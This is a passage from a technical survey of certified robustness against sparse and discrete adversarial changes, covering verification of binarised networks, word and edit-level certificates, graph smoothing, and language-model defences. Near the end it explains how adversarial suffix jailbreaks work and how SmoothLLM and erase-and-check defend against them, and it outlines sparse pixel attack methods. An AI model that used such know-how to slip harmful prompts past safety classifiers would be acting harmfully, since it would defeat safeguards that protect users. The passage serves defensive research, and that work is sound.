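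The random methods' guarantees also hold only with a stated confidence, so a certificate can be false. The user can also see a different class from the one the exact vote would choose, because the certificate concerns the vote over all possible copies and the user sees an estimate from a sample. Levine and Feizi estimate the vote separately and let the classifier abstain when the vote is too close, which happened for 0.45% of MNIST images at k = 45. The methods that use separate pixels, bands or boxes avoid both kinds of error.

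Running the base network thousands of times is slow. Jia and colleagues' version of ablation uses up to 100,000 copies and took 5.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests. Hammoudeh and Lowd's own ensemble took 0.007 seconds, although it took about ten times as long to train on one machine. Both were much faster than FocusBranch, which needed about five minutes to prove robustness to three changed pixels on the same dataset. But a user who doesn't need a certificate can get an answer much faster from an ordinary network.

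The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid, and its size depends on how much of the image a defence has to hide. In Levine and Feizi's tests, an ordinary network labelled 93.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 78.3% for their ablation classifier with k = 75. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from about 76% to 61%. Double masking loses very little accuracy. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, PatchCleanser was 83.9% accurate with a network that reached 84.8% on its own.

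Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose attackers can change 13 pixels and always fool the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble is correct on 62.4% of unaltered images and at least half of the attacked ones. If all errors are equally bad, the ensemble is guaranteed to make fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 38% of the images.

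## Is verification easier when the inputs are binary?

With binary inputs, an attacker still chooses which features to change, but each changed feature has only one possible new value. This removes one of the two difficulties of the t-ball. The problem is still NP-complete for networks with several layers. But if the network's internal values are also binary, a verifier can encode the whole problem exactly as a logical formula and, for small networks, count the adversarial inputs.

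### Why the choice of distance matters less

Suppose two binary inputs differ in t features, where t is at least 1. Each difference has size 1, so

L1 distance = t, L2 distance = √t and L∞ distance = 1.

When every input is 0 or 1, the L1 and L2 distances depend only on the number of flipped inputs. The L∞ distance is 0 if nothing flips and 1 otherwise, so an L∞ ball with a radius below 1 contains only the original input, and one with a radius of 1 contains every input. Hamming distance, which counts the flips, is therefore the natural choice.

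The ball is also finite, with 1 + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, t) inputs. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels and t = 5, that is about 2.45 trillion inputs, which is still too many to check one at a time.

### Counting flips in logic

A SAT solver works with true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables or their negations with OR, and the solver looks for values that make every clause true. To verify robustness, we write clauses that describe the network, require a different label and limit the number of flipped inputs. If no solution exists, the network is robust to flips within that limit.

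*BDD4BNN* gives an example with the original input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and t = 2. The first three features have flipped if they are now false, and the last two if they are now true. Counting true as 1, the limit is

NOT x₁ + NOT x₂ + NOT x₃ + x₄ + x₅ ≤ 2.

This is a cardinality constraint, which limits how many of several conditions can hold at once. A single clause cannot express a sum, so we have to translate the constraint into a set of clauses. We could write one clause for every set of three features, requiring at least one of them to keep its value. That takes only 10 clauses here, but 3.2 × 10¹⁴ for 784 pixels and t = 5.

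A sequential counter is much shorter. Let fᵢ be true if feature i has flipped, and let r(i, j) be true if at least j of the first i features have flipped. Then

r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) OR (fᵢ AND r(i − 1, j − 1)).

In other words, there were already j flips, or there were j − 1 and feature i adds another. For the altered input (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), the counter gives:

| After feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
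|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has this feature flipped? | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| At least 1 flip so far | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| At least 2 flips so far | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| At least 3 flips so far | no | no | no | no | no |

The solver requires the bottom-right entry to be "no", so it allows this input. If the fifth feature flipped too, that entry would become "yes". For 784 pixels and t = 5, the counter needs 784 × 6 = 4,704 extra variables and at most four clauses per variable.

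### Networks that only count

In a binarised neural network, the weights and the outputs of the hidden units are all +1 or −1. Such networks use little memory and power, which makes them attractive for small devices.

Suppose a unit has n inputs and a constant b, and its output is positive when the weighted sum plus b is at least 0. Each input contributes +1 if its sign matches its weight and −1 if it does not. If a of the inputs match, the sum is a − (n − a) = 2a − n, so the output is positive exactly when

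a ≥ (n − b)/2.

Every unit is therefore also a cardinality constraint. For example, with weights +1, +1 and −1 and b = 0, at least two of the conditions x₁, x₂ and NOT x₃ must hold. Since a is a whole number, we can round the threshold up without error.

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, used this idea to translate a deep network exactly into logic for the first time. Their MNIST network had 500 hidden units, and the formulas for their test networks averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. When every pixel could change by one brightness level, a standard SAT solver decided 180 of 200 images within five minutes each.

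In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) built cardinality constraints into the solver. Their solver keeps a running count for each constraint. If at most five conditions may hold and five already do, it immediately sets the rest to false. This made verification more than 100 times faster than with the unmodified solver.

Training networks to be easier to verify made an even larger difference, so binary values alone do not explain the short solving times. On one convolutional MNIST network, discouraging high thresholds cut the average solving time from about 41 minutes to 5 milliseconds, while accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%.

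Both papers tested L∞ changes to images with several brightness levels, and so did the other SAT-based verifiers listed in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025). The L∞ limit is easy to replace with a limit on flips, but the running times may not apply to the new problem. Narodytska and colleagues' network first turns each grey pixel black or white, so a slight change in brightness can flip only the pixels near their thresholds. Those pixels can be identified in advance, whereas a Hamming-distance attacker can flip any t pixels.

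Kim and Luedtke use integer programming instead of SAT, and measure changes mainly by L1 distance, which equals Hamming distance on binary inputs. Before solving the full problem, they go through the network layer by layer, find units whose output can't change, and fix their values. This leaves the main solver fewer cases to check. In the same amount of time, their method verified robustness to larger changes than earlier integer programming methods could. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) translates the problem for Ising machines, hardware designed to minimise functions of binary variables.

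### Proofs that another program can check

Binarised networks largely avoid the rounding problem described earlier, which *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) also warns about. A binarised unit only compares whole numbers, so a verifier can reproduce its calculation exactly.

A bug in the solver could still make it wrongly report that no adversarial input exists. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a solver that writes out a proof, which a separate, formally verified program checks.

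They tested it on 960 Hamming-distance problems, of which 835 had an adversarial input. The solver proved that the other 125 had none, and the checker confirmed 124 of these proofs. With the usual translation into clauses, the best result was 77. The checker also exposed a bug in their solver that would have been hard to find by ordinary testing.

### Finding the nearest input of another class

A binary decision diagram is a flowchart for a yes-or-no function. Each node branches on whether one feature is 0 or 1, and each path ends at an output. Paths can share nodes, so a diagram can be far smaller than a list of all inputs.

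Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a unit that outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

On binary inputs, this happens exactly when at least two of A, B and NOT C hold, so the unit computes the same function as the one with weights of ±1. We can draw its diagram with four nodes, starting at C. Two of the nodes test A: A₀ after C = 0, and A₁ after C = 1.

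Take the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, for which the output is 1. To find the nearest input with output 0, we work backwards from the ends of the diagram. An end with output 0 needs no flips, and an end with output 1 can never become 0, so its value is infinite. At every other node,

flips needed = the smaller of (flips needed after keeping the feature) and (1 + flips needed after changing it).

| Node | If the feature is 0 | If the feature is 1 | Flips needed from here |
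|---|---|---|---|
| B | output 0 | output 1 | 1 |
| A₀ | go to B | output 1 | 2 |
| A₁ | output 0 | go to B | 1 |
| C | go to A₀ | go to A₁ | 2 |

At C, keeping the value leads to A₀, which is two flips from output 0. Changing it takes one flip and leads to A₁, which is one flip from output 0. Either way, the nearest input with output 0 is two flips away, so the maximum safe radius is 1. The method visits each node once, so it is fast whenever the diagram is small, even if the radius is large.

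Shi and colleagues compiled two small convolutional networks that distinguish 1s from 2s in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. The networks were 98.2% and 96.9% accurate, but changing the label a network gave a test image took an average of 4.47 pixel flips for one and 2.61 for the other. They also computed the exact averages over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, 11.77 and 3.62. Nearly all of those images are noise, so the averages for the test images are more informative.

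Building the diagram is the difficult part. Shi and colleagues tried to compile single units with 256 inputs and ordinary weights into diagrams. When they kept five digits of each weight, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Keeping two digits gave much smaller diagrams and was still enough for 98.6% accuracy at telling 0s from 1s. Weights of ±1 keep the diagram for each unit small, but combining many units can still produce a huge one.

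### Counting the adversarial inputs

BDD4BNN compiles the network only for the images in the t-ball, not for every possible input. It starts with a diagram of the ball, which has (t + 1)(n − t) nodes. For t = 5 and 784 pixels, 4,674 nodes represent all 2.45 trillion images in the ball. It then adds the network layer by layer, keeping only the values that the previous layer can produce from those images. This gives one diagram per class, containing exactly the images in the ball that receive that label, and a pass over each diagram counts them.

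The search for the maximum safe radius starts at t = 3. If the ball contains an adversarial input, the search shrinks the ball until none remain. Otherwise, it expands the ball by one flip and checks only the added images. A user can also allow a small share of adversarial inputs, such as 3%.

The table shows the radii for four networks, using one MNIST image of each digit. Three of the networks take images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels.

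| Pixels | Hidden units | Test accuracy | Images misclassified | Safe radii of the other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 75.2% | 4 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 100 | 70 | 71.1% | 6 | 0, 0, 2, 3 |
| 100 | 150 | 77.4% | 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| 784 | 180 | 88.2% | 1 | 0, and 6 for eight images |

The eight radii of 6 are probably where the search stopped. They stay at 6 even when up to 3% of the inputs are allowed to be adversarial. If 6 were the true limit both with and without this allowance, each image would have no adversarial inputs within six flips but more than 3% within seven, which is very unlikely for all eight images. We should therefore treat these radii as lower bounds.

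Counting adversarial neighbours distinguishes an image with one from an image with thousands, but an average over images can mislead. For the largest network in the table, an average of 9.3% of the inputs within two flips of an image were adversarial. All the adversarial inputs were near two of the ten images, and the network had misclassified one of those two before any flips.

Another option is to approximate the count. Yang and colleagues' tool estimates the count to within a factor of 1.8 with at least 80% confidence, and produced checked results for 827 of the 960 problems.

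### How far decision diagrams reach

BDD4BNN was tested on eight networks, with ten images each and a limit of eight hours per case. It built the diagrams for all 80 cases at t = 4, for 75 at t = 5 and for 48 at t = 6. On the network with 100 pixels and 100 hidden units, the average time rose from 0.65 seconds at t = 2 to nearly five hours at t = 5. At t = 6, all ten cases on that network ran out of memory.

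The network with 784 pixels and 180 hidden units took only four minutes on average at t = 6. Its first hidden layer has 30 units, so there are fewer combinations of values to record. The number of units per layer seems to matter more than the number of pixels.

FocusBranch can often prove radii at least as large as these for grey images, on networks with more units. Solvers with built-in cardinality constraints do not give exact counts, but they can handle larger binarised networks than decision diagrams can. According to Yang and colleagues, these networks can have thousands of units.

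### What binarising an image loses

Turning an image black and white discards its shades. Jia and Rinard reached 97.1% accuracy on MNIST by rounding brightness to steps of 0.1. An earlier network of the same design with black-and-white inputs reached 95.2%. Binary weights and hidden values reduce accuracy much more on harder images. On CIFAR-10, their networks trained to withstand changes of 2/255 were about 47% accurate, while ordinary networks with the same layout reached 61%.

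A robustness proof for black-and-white inputs can also cover grey images. If the classifier first turns each grey pixel black or white by comparing it with a fixed threshold, changing t grey pixels flips at most t binary ones. A proof that the classifier withstands up to t flips therefore covers changes of any size to t grey pixels. This does not follow if the classifier shrinks the image first, because one original pixel may then affect several pixels in the smaller image.

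Rounding to steps of 0.1 keeps more information, but each changed pixel then has ten possible new values. The solver represents each pixel's value with several true-or-false variables, so it must count changed pixels rather than changed variables.

### Malware and features that an attacker can only add

Some data is binary from the start. *HashTran-DNN* (Li, Baral and colleagues, 2018) studies detectors that classify Android apps from binary features, such as whether an app contains a particular component. An attacker who alters a malicious app has to keep it working. Adding an unused component often doesn't affect how the app runs, but removing an existing one may disable the attack.

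We can require in SAT that the attacker only add features. This takes one extra clause for each feature the app already has, stating that the feature must stay. The restriction hardly reduces the number of cases. If an app has 50 of 10,000 possible features, the attacker can still change about 97.5% of the sets of five features.

Limiting the allowed flips can change whether an attack succeeds, though. Suppose output 1 in the three-feature example means malware. An app with A and B but not C is two flips from evading the detector. Any two flips will work, but every pair includes removing A or B. If the attacker can only add C, the detector still flags the app. An app with only A, however, evades detection if the attacker adds C.

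We can apply this rule directly to the decision diagram by ignoring every branch that removes a feature. We can also give each change its own weight instead of counting every flip as 1, and the same pass then finds the attack with the lowest total weight.

A small t may still be the wrong limit for malware, because adding 100 unused components may take little more effort than adding one. One attack that Li and colleagues tested makes a malicious app resemble a chosen harmless one, and may change many features. Their defence hashes the features before classifying the app, and they report that it was effective against all four attacks they tried. One of the hashes they describe picks random features, much like randomised ablation. But a single network receives all the hashes together, so there are no separate votes to count and the defence gives no certified radius.

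## What can be guaranteed for words, edits and graph edges?

Texts, program files and graphs are discrete, like black-and-white images, but they do not fit the binary setting as well. A word can have many replacements, an inserted byte shifts everything after it, and almost all of a graph's possible edges are absent. Researchers have adapted interval bounds, smoothing and Lipschitz constants to these cases. For text, the certificates typically cover changes to a few words or to one or two characters. For program files, they can cover changes to more than a hundred bytes, though that is less than a thousandth of a typical file.

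### Replacing every word at once

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets an attacker replace every word of a film review at once, choosing each replacement from a list of up to eight similar words. Half of the reviews in IMDB, a standard collection, then have at least 10³¹ possible versions.

A text network first turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. For each position, Jia and colleagues take the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the original word and its replacements. If these embeddings are (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6), the box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in one direction and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the other. The whole text now has a box neighbourhood, so interval bound propagation works as it does for images. The box suits this attacker because every word can change. Its only excess is the points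 between the embeddings that correspond to no word.

To reduce that excess, Jia and colleagues put a trainable layer before the box, so that training can arrange similar words so that a box fits them closely. Without this layer, none of their convolutional networks exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews used for tuning. With it, certified accuracy on 1,000 test reviews was 74.2%, compared with 0.1% after ordinary training, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Computing all 1,000 certificates took five seconds.

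Giving similar words the same embedding would be simpler and would automatically make the network robust, but the network could then no longer distinguish some words with opposite meanings, because similarity spreads along chains of words. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would end up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

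Interval bounds work only for shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried them on BERT, a much deeper language model, and got no usable result because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. Its own method uses smoothing and certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. Smoothing over synonyms can also reduce accuracy. In the same tests, an earlier method called SAFER gained some robustness, but its accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

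### Replacing at most t words

If the attacker may change only t words, the box is much too large, as it is for pixels. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) replace it with a smaller shape. They take the embedding of each text that differs from the original in one word and move it t times as far from the original embedding. The shape is the convex hull of these points and the original embedding. It contains every text with t replaced words, because the embedding of such a text is the average of t of these points, one for each replacement.

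A first-layer unit's lowest value over this shape is its original value minus t times the largest fall that any single replacement can cause. The bound over the L1-like polytope described earlier has the same form. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that their top-t bound, which adds up the effects of t different words, also applies to text if each word's embedding does not depend on its neighbours.

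For example, suppose a unit has the value 10 and takes input from five words, whose replacements can lower it by at most 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The lower bounds are:

| Words that may change (t) | Box | Scaled convex hull | Top-t bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

At t = 3, the scaled hull is already worse than the box. Each word has a finite list of replacements, so we can try them all to find the largest effect that replacing the word can have on a first-layer unit. This makes the top-t bound exact for that unit.

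Huang, Stanforth and colleagues tested typing errors on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Each character could change only to one neighbouring key on the keyboard, and at most three characters could change, but one sentence still had 1.4 million versions. A network trained with their bounds classified 74.2% of the unaltered sentences correctly, and 73.1% of sentences stayed correct in every version. An ordinary network classified 79.8% of the unaltered sentences correctly, but only 10.3% stayed correct in every version.

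These shares come from trying every version, so they do not depend on how tight the bounds are. Trying every version is practical when the lists of synonyms are short. With up to three words replaced, no SST sentence had more than 5,136 versions. Computing the bounds takes only two runs of the network for any t, but the bounds were very loose for networks not trained with them.

### When any word may replace any other

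Randomised ablation needs no list of replacements. RanMASK (Zeng and colleagues, 2021) hides random words instead of random pixels, and its guarantee covers any replacement for up to t words. However, sentences are short, so each word appears in a large share of the copies. If a sentence has 20 words and each copy shows six, two changed words can affect 52% of the copies, so the method can certify at most one changed word. Showing only two words raises this limit to five, but two words often give little information about the sentence.

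A guarantee against arbitrary word replacements can also force a classifier to make mistakes. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, point out that replacing one word can turn "likes" into either "loves" or "hates". If a classifier that has to tell approval from disapproval is certified on the original sentence against any one-word replacement, it must give both new sentences the same label, and one label will be wrong. Allowing only good synonyms avoids this. A guarantee for a few replacements from a sensible list may therefore be more useful than one for many replacements from the whole dictionary.

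### Insertions and deletions

Hamming distance compares two sequences position by position, so it is a poor measure when an attacker can insert or delete. ABCDEF and XABCDE differ in all six positions, but their Levenshtein distance is only 2, because inserting an X at the front and deleting the F turns the first into the second. If the attacker only inserts the X, the lengths differ and Hamming distance is undefined.

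For sequences of equal length, the Levenshtein distance is never larger than the Hamming distance, because replacing each differing element always turns one sequence into the other. A Levenshtein certificate with radius r therefore also covers r replacements. A Hamming certificate with radius r does not necessarily cover r edits. For example, a Hamming certificate for five changes would not cover XABCDE.

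Interval bounds are hard to extend to insertions because they need fixed-length input. The two main alternatives are to smooth a classifier by deleting elements and to limit how much one edit can change a network's scores.

### Smoothing by deletion

RS-Del makes copies of a sequence by deleting each element independently with probability p. The guarantee covers insertions and replacements as well as deletions, even though the copies are made only by deletion.

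The two strings above show why. If a copy of ABCDEF loses the F and a copy of XABCDE loses the X, both become random parts of ABCDE, and any given result is equally likely for both. Each of these deletions happens with probability p, so the share of votes for any label can differ by at most 1 − p between the two strings. In general, the proof uses the longest sequence that both inputs contain in the same order and the probability that everything outside it is deleted.

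Let s be the winning label's share of the vote. After r edits of one kind, its share is at least

- s − (1 − pʳ) if the attacker replaced r elements,
- s · pʳ if the attacker inserted r elements,
- 1 − (1 − s)/pʳ if the attacker deleted r elements.

The bound for replacements is the lowest of these, and it also holds for any mixture of r edits. With two labels, the certificate is the largest r for which the bound is at least one half. For example, if p is 99.5% and the winning label has 98% of the vote, the certificate covers 130 arbitrary edits, 134 if the attacker can only insert, and 642 if the attacker can only delete.

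Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv, a network that reads a program file as a sequence of bytes and classifies it as malicious or benign. Without smoothing, MalConv was 98.9% accurate on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs. The table shows their reported accuracy and median certificates for the smoothed classifier, next to the largest certificate the formula allows for a unanimous vote.

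| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Largest possible certificate | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 138 | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 692 | 688 |

The votes are nearly unanimous, so a better base network could hardly enlarge the typical certificate, and the only way to enlarge it much is to delete more bytes. Program files tolerate this surprisingly well because they are long. A file of 250,000 bytes still has about 1,250 left after 99.5% are deleted. The method did less well on another collection, VTFeed, where deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

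Certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 91% at 128 bytes, and each certificate took on the order of a thousand runs of the network. Huang and colleagues also ran a common set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of files and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But the median certificate of 137 bytes is only 0.06% of a file, and a malware author may find it easy to insert far more than that.

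A defender can shift the protection towards malicious files, since attackers gain little by making a harmless program look dangerous. Huang and colleagues raised the median certificate for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, with the same accuracy, by changing how many votes each label needs. The formula implies that a certificate this large is possible only if about 5% of the votes or fewer are enough to call a file malicious. Their method can also count edits by machine instruction instead of by byte, so that any changes within one instruction count as one edit.

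### Limiting the effect of one edit

The Lipschitz method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, described earlier, needs no votes. When the network has one convolutional layer, the bound for K, the most that one edit can change the margin, is a product of three factors:

- The effect on the embeddings. This is the greatest distance between two character vectors or, because an insertion adds a whole vector, the greatest length of one, whichever is larger.
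- The effect of the convolutional layer. A filter that spans ten characters passes over each character ten times, so the sizes of its ten blocks of weights add up.
- The effect on the margin, which depends on how much the final weights for the two classes differ.

Each extra layer contributes another factor.

Ordinary training makes K far too large for this. On SST-2, a version of the SST collection, ordinary networks were 86% to 89% accurate, but K was between 129 and 2,850 and none of the texts had a certificate. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues forced K down to 1, accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%. The table shows the networks with the most texts verified at distance 2. At distance 1, the researchers could also try every possible edit, which gives nearly the true share of robust texts.

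| Texts | Accuracy | Robust to 1 edit, by trying every edit | Verified for 1 edit | Verified for 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 69.6% | 61.0% | 28.7% | 6.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

The Fake-News results cover only 50 articles because trying every edit took about 16 minutes per article, while the Lipschitz certificate took 0.014 seconds. Longer texts were easier to verify on AG-News and SST-2, probably because one character matters less in them.

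For single edits to short texts, checking every possible edit works better than the Lipschitz certificate. It takes two to 30 seconds per text on SST-2 and AG-News and verifies far more texts. The certificate becomes useful at two edits, where exhaustive checking took too long. But the certificate does not cover current language models. These models group characters into tokens before the network processes them, so one edit can change how the surrounding text is divided. Transformers, which these models use, also have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form.

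### Graphs, where nearly every entry is zero

A graph network might classify scientific papers by topic, using the words in each paper and the citations between papers. The citations are the graph's edges, and we can store them in a table with a row and a column for every paper and a 1 wherever an edge exists. A Hamming-distance attacker can change up to t entries, adding or removing edges anywhere in the graph.

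Smoothing by flipping every entry at the same rate works badly for sparse graphs. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, give the example of Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 papers and about 7.9 million entries in its adjacency matrix. A flip rate of 1% adds about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per paper, while the average paper has only six real ones. The random edges obscure the real structure, and the guarantee is still tiny, because by the worst-case argument of Lee and colleagues a label would need more than 99.4% of the vote to withstand a single changed edge at this rate.

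Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two rates. Each copy loses an existing edge with probability p₋ and gains an absent one with probability p₊. In one experiment they set p₋ to 40% and p₊ to 0.002%, which adds only about 160 edges to a graph of this size. The same method works for the words in each paper, which form another table of mostly zeros.

When the noise removes and adds entries at different rates, the certificates for removals and additions also differ. Suppose the noise turns each 1 into a 0 with probability p₋ = 60% and each 0 into a 1 with probability p₊ = 1%, and the winning label has 90% of the vote. If the attacker changes one entry from 0 to 1, that entry is 0 in 99% of the noisy copies of the original input and in 60% of the copies of the altered one. In the worst case, all the winner's votes come from copies with a 0 there, and its share falls to 0.9 · 60/99 = 54.5%,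 which is still a majority. A second addition could reduce it to 33%.

Removals do less harm than additions. In the worst case, all the losing votes come from copies in which the removed entries are 0, and each removal makes those copies 99/60 = 1.65 times as common. Three removals raise the losing share from 10% to 45%, and a fourth would raise it to 74%. The guarantee for this input therefore covers one addition or three removals. It also covers one addition combined with one removal, which leaves the winning share at 51%, but not one addition combined with two removals.

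Only the changed entries matter in this calculation, because every other entry behaves the same way in both sets of copies. For a additions and d removals, sorting the copies into a + d + 1 groups is enough, however large the graph is. On ImageNet with a single flip rate, this gives the same certificates as Lee and colleagues' method in 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days, not counting the time to collect the votes.

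The next table shows average certified radii on Cora-ML when the attacker changes the words recorded for the papers. The ablation method is Levine and Feizi's.

| Smoothing | Removals | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| One flip rate of 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Ablation, keeping 20% of entries | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₋ = 60%, p₊ = 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₋ = 80%, p₊ = 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₋ = 80%, p₊ = 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

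Certifying all the test papers with a million copies took less than 25 minutes, and each certificate holds with 99% confidence.

Edges are harder to certify than words, and added edges are the hardest. An average paper has only six citations, so a few added ones can outweigh the real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the graph networks they tested is really robust to changes in structure.

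The radius a defender needs depends on when the attack happens. If the graph is clean now and an attacker may add edges later, the defender needs the radius for additions. If an attacker has already added edges, removing them would recover the clean graph, so the defender needs the radius for removals. This radius, the larger of the two, guarantees that the label is the same as it would have been on the clean graph.

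### Large language models

Smoothing treats the base model as a black box, so it can be applied to a commercial language model whose parameters are secret. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this with ChatGPT-3.5. It replaces random words in each copy with similar ones, discards copies whose meaning seems to have drifted, and counts the model's votes on the rest. The paper reports average certified radii of 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. Under the same conditions, RanMASK reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

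These radii depend on assumptions that are hard to justify. In the ablation bound, Δ is the share of copies that show a changed word. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a stability factor γ between 0 and 1, where γ = 1 gives the usual bound. Using a smaller γ means assuming that many copies keep their label despite showing a changed word, whatever word the attacker chose, which is close to what a certificate is meant to prove.

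The ablation proof also requires that a hidden word not influence the copy. In *CluCERT*, the substitutes come from a dictionary of synonyms and from words with similar embeddings, so they depend on the word they replace. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the copies that hide this word will contain synonyms of "polite". Discarding copies can also increase the share that an attack affects. If 60% of the copies remain, an attack that affects 10% of all copies may affect a sixth of those that remain.

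Finally, the radius applies to a shortened text, which contains only the words a language model selects as most important. One change to the original could alter this selection in several places. The reported numbers are therefore better read as estimates of robustness than as guarantees for the text a user submits. For GSM8K, a guarantee against arbitrary replacements would be undesirable, since changing one number in a problem usually changes the correct answer.

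Other work addresses jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it should refuse. Some append a string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes a defence called SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and combines the outcomes. It relies on the observation that these suffixes are fragile, since inserting random characters amounting to 10% of the suffix, or altering a contiguous 10% of it, reduced the attacks' success rate to below 1%.

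The original guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes that a suffix never works once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) weakens this assumption by allowing the suffix to keep working with probability at most ε. Suppose 90% of the copies have at least k changes in the suffix and ε is 10%. Each copy is harmless with probability at least 0.9 · 0.9 = 81%. With five independent copies and a majority vote, the defence succeeds with probability at least 94.9%.

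This guarantee is very different from a certified radius because k counts the defender's changes rather than the attacker's, and the suffix can be as long or unusual as the attacker likes. However, the guarantee holds only for suffixes that are fragile in the assumed way, which we can test on known suffixes but not prove for new ones. It also assumes that the attacker cannot see the random changes and adapt to them. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes a newer smoothing defence and reports that it also works against attacks adapted to it.

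Kumar and colleagues' 2023 filter, erase-and-check, comes closer to an ordinary certificate. To guard against up to 20 tokens added to the end of a prompt, it erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs a safety classifier on every version, including the full prompt. If the classifier flags any version, the filter blocks the prompt. One of the 21 versions is the harmful request without the added tokens, so whatever those tokens are, the filter blocks the prompt if the classifier would have flagged the original request.

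This certifies that added tokens cannot hide a harmful prompt that the classifier recognises. It does not cover prompts that the classifier misses anyway, and it makes false alarms more likely, because a harmless prompt has 21 chances to be flagged. If the added tokens can be anywhere, the number of versions to check grows as quickly as the number of pixel sets does for images. Erasing up to five tokens from a 100-token prompt gives about 79 million versions.

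## How far are the guarantees from the smallest known attacks?

For changes to three pixels, the gap between proofs and attacks has closed on some small networks. On the 11 MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks that Deng and colleagues tested at several values of t, every correctly classified image has, at t = 3, either a known adversarial example or a proof that none exists. A gap remains at five and six pixels, and it is wide for smoothed classifiers. How informative the gap is depends on the quality of the attacks.

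### How attacks choose pixels

Hamming distance has no useful gradient, so saliency methods such as JSMA use the gradient of the network's scores instead. They rank pixels by their effect on the scores, then change the highest-ranked ones. Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, uses no gradient. It starts with t random pixels, repeatedly swaps some of them for others with random extreme colours, and keeps a swap only if it brings the image closer to being misclassified.

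An attack needs far fewer attempts if it keeps only the changes that help, as a calculation in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to an attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs ten of the useful ones. If the attacker tries sets of 20 without learning which pixels help, at most about one attempt in 70 million succeeds. Swapping one random pixel at a time and keeping the swaps that help takes about 300 steps on average.

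A third approach replaces the count of changed features with a smooth function. σ-zero, the attack by Cinà and colleagues, uses the approximation given earlier and minimises

L(z) + (smooth count of changes)/n,

where L(z) is 0 if the network misclassifies z, and the margin plus 1 if it does not. While the label is still correct, the attack mainly lowers the margin. Once the label is wrong, only the count remains, so the attack tries to undo changes until the label becomes correct again.

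The smooth count does not work well alone because it leaves tiny changes in almost every feature, so after each step σ-zero sets all changes smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image fools the network and falls otherwise.

On four ImageNet networks, σ-zero's median attack changed between 3 and 23 channel values out of 150,528. These medians are somewhat too low because they count images the network already misclassifies as needing no changes. On one of the networks, σ-zero needed 13 values and took 2.8 seconds per image, while the closest competitor needed 14 values and took 205 seconds. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also uses a smoothed count, with versions for single values, whole pixels and groups of pixels.

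### A stronger attack

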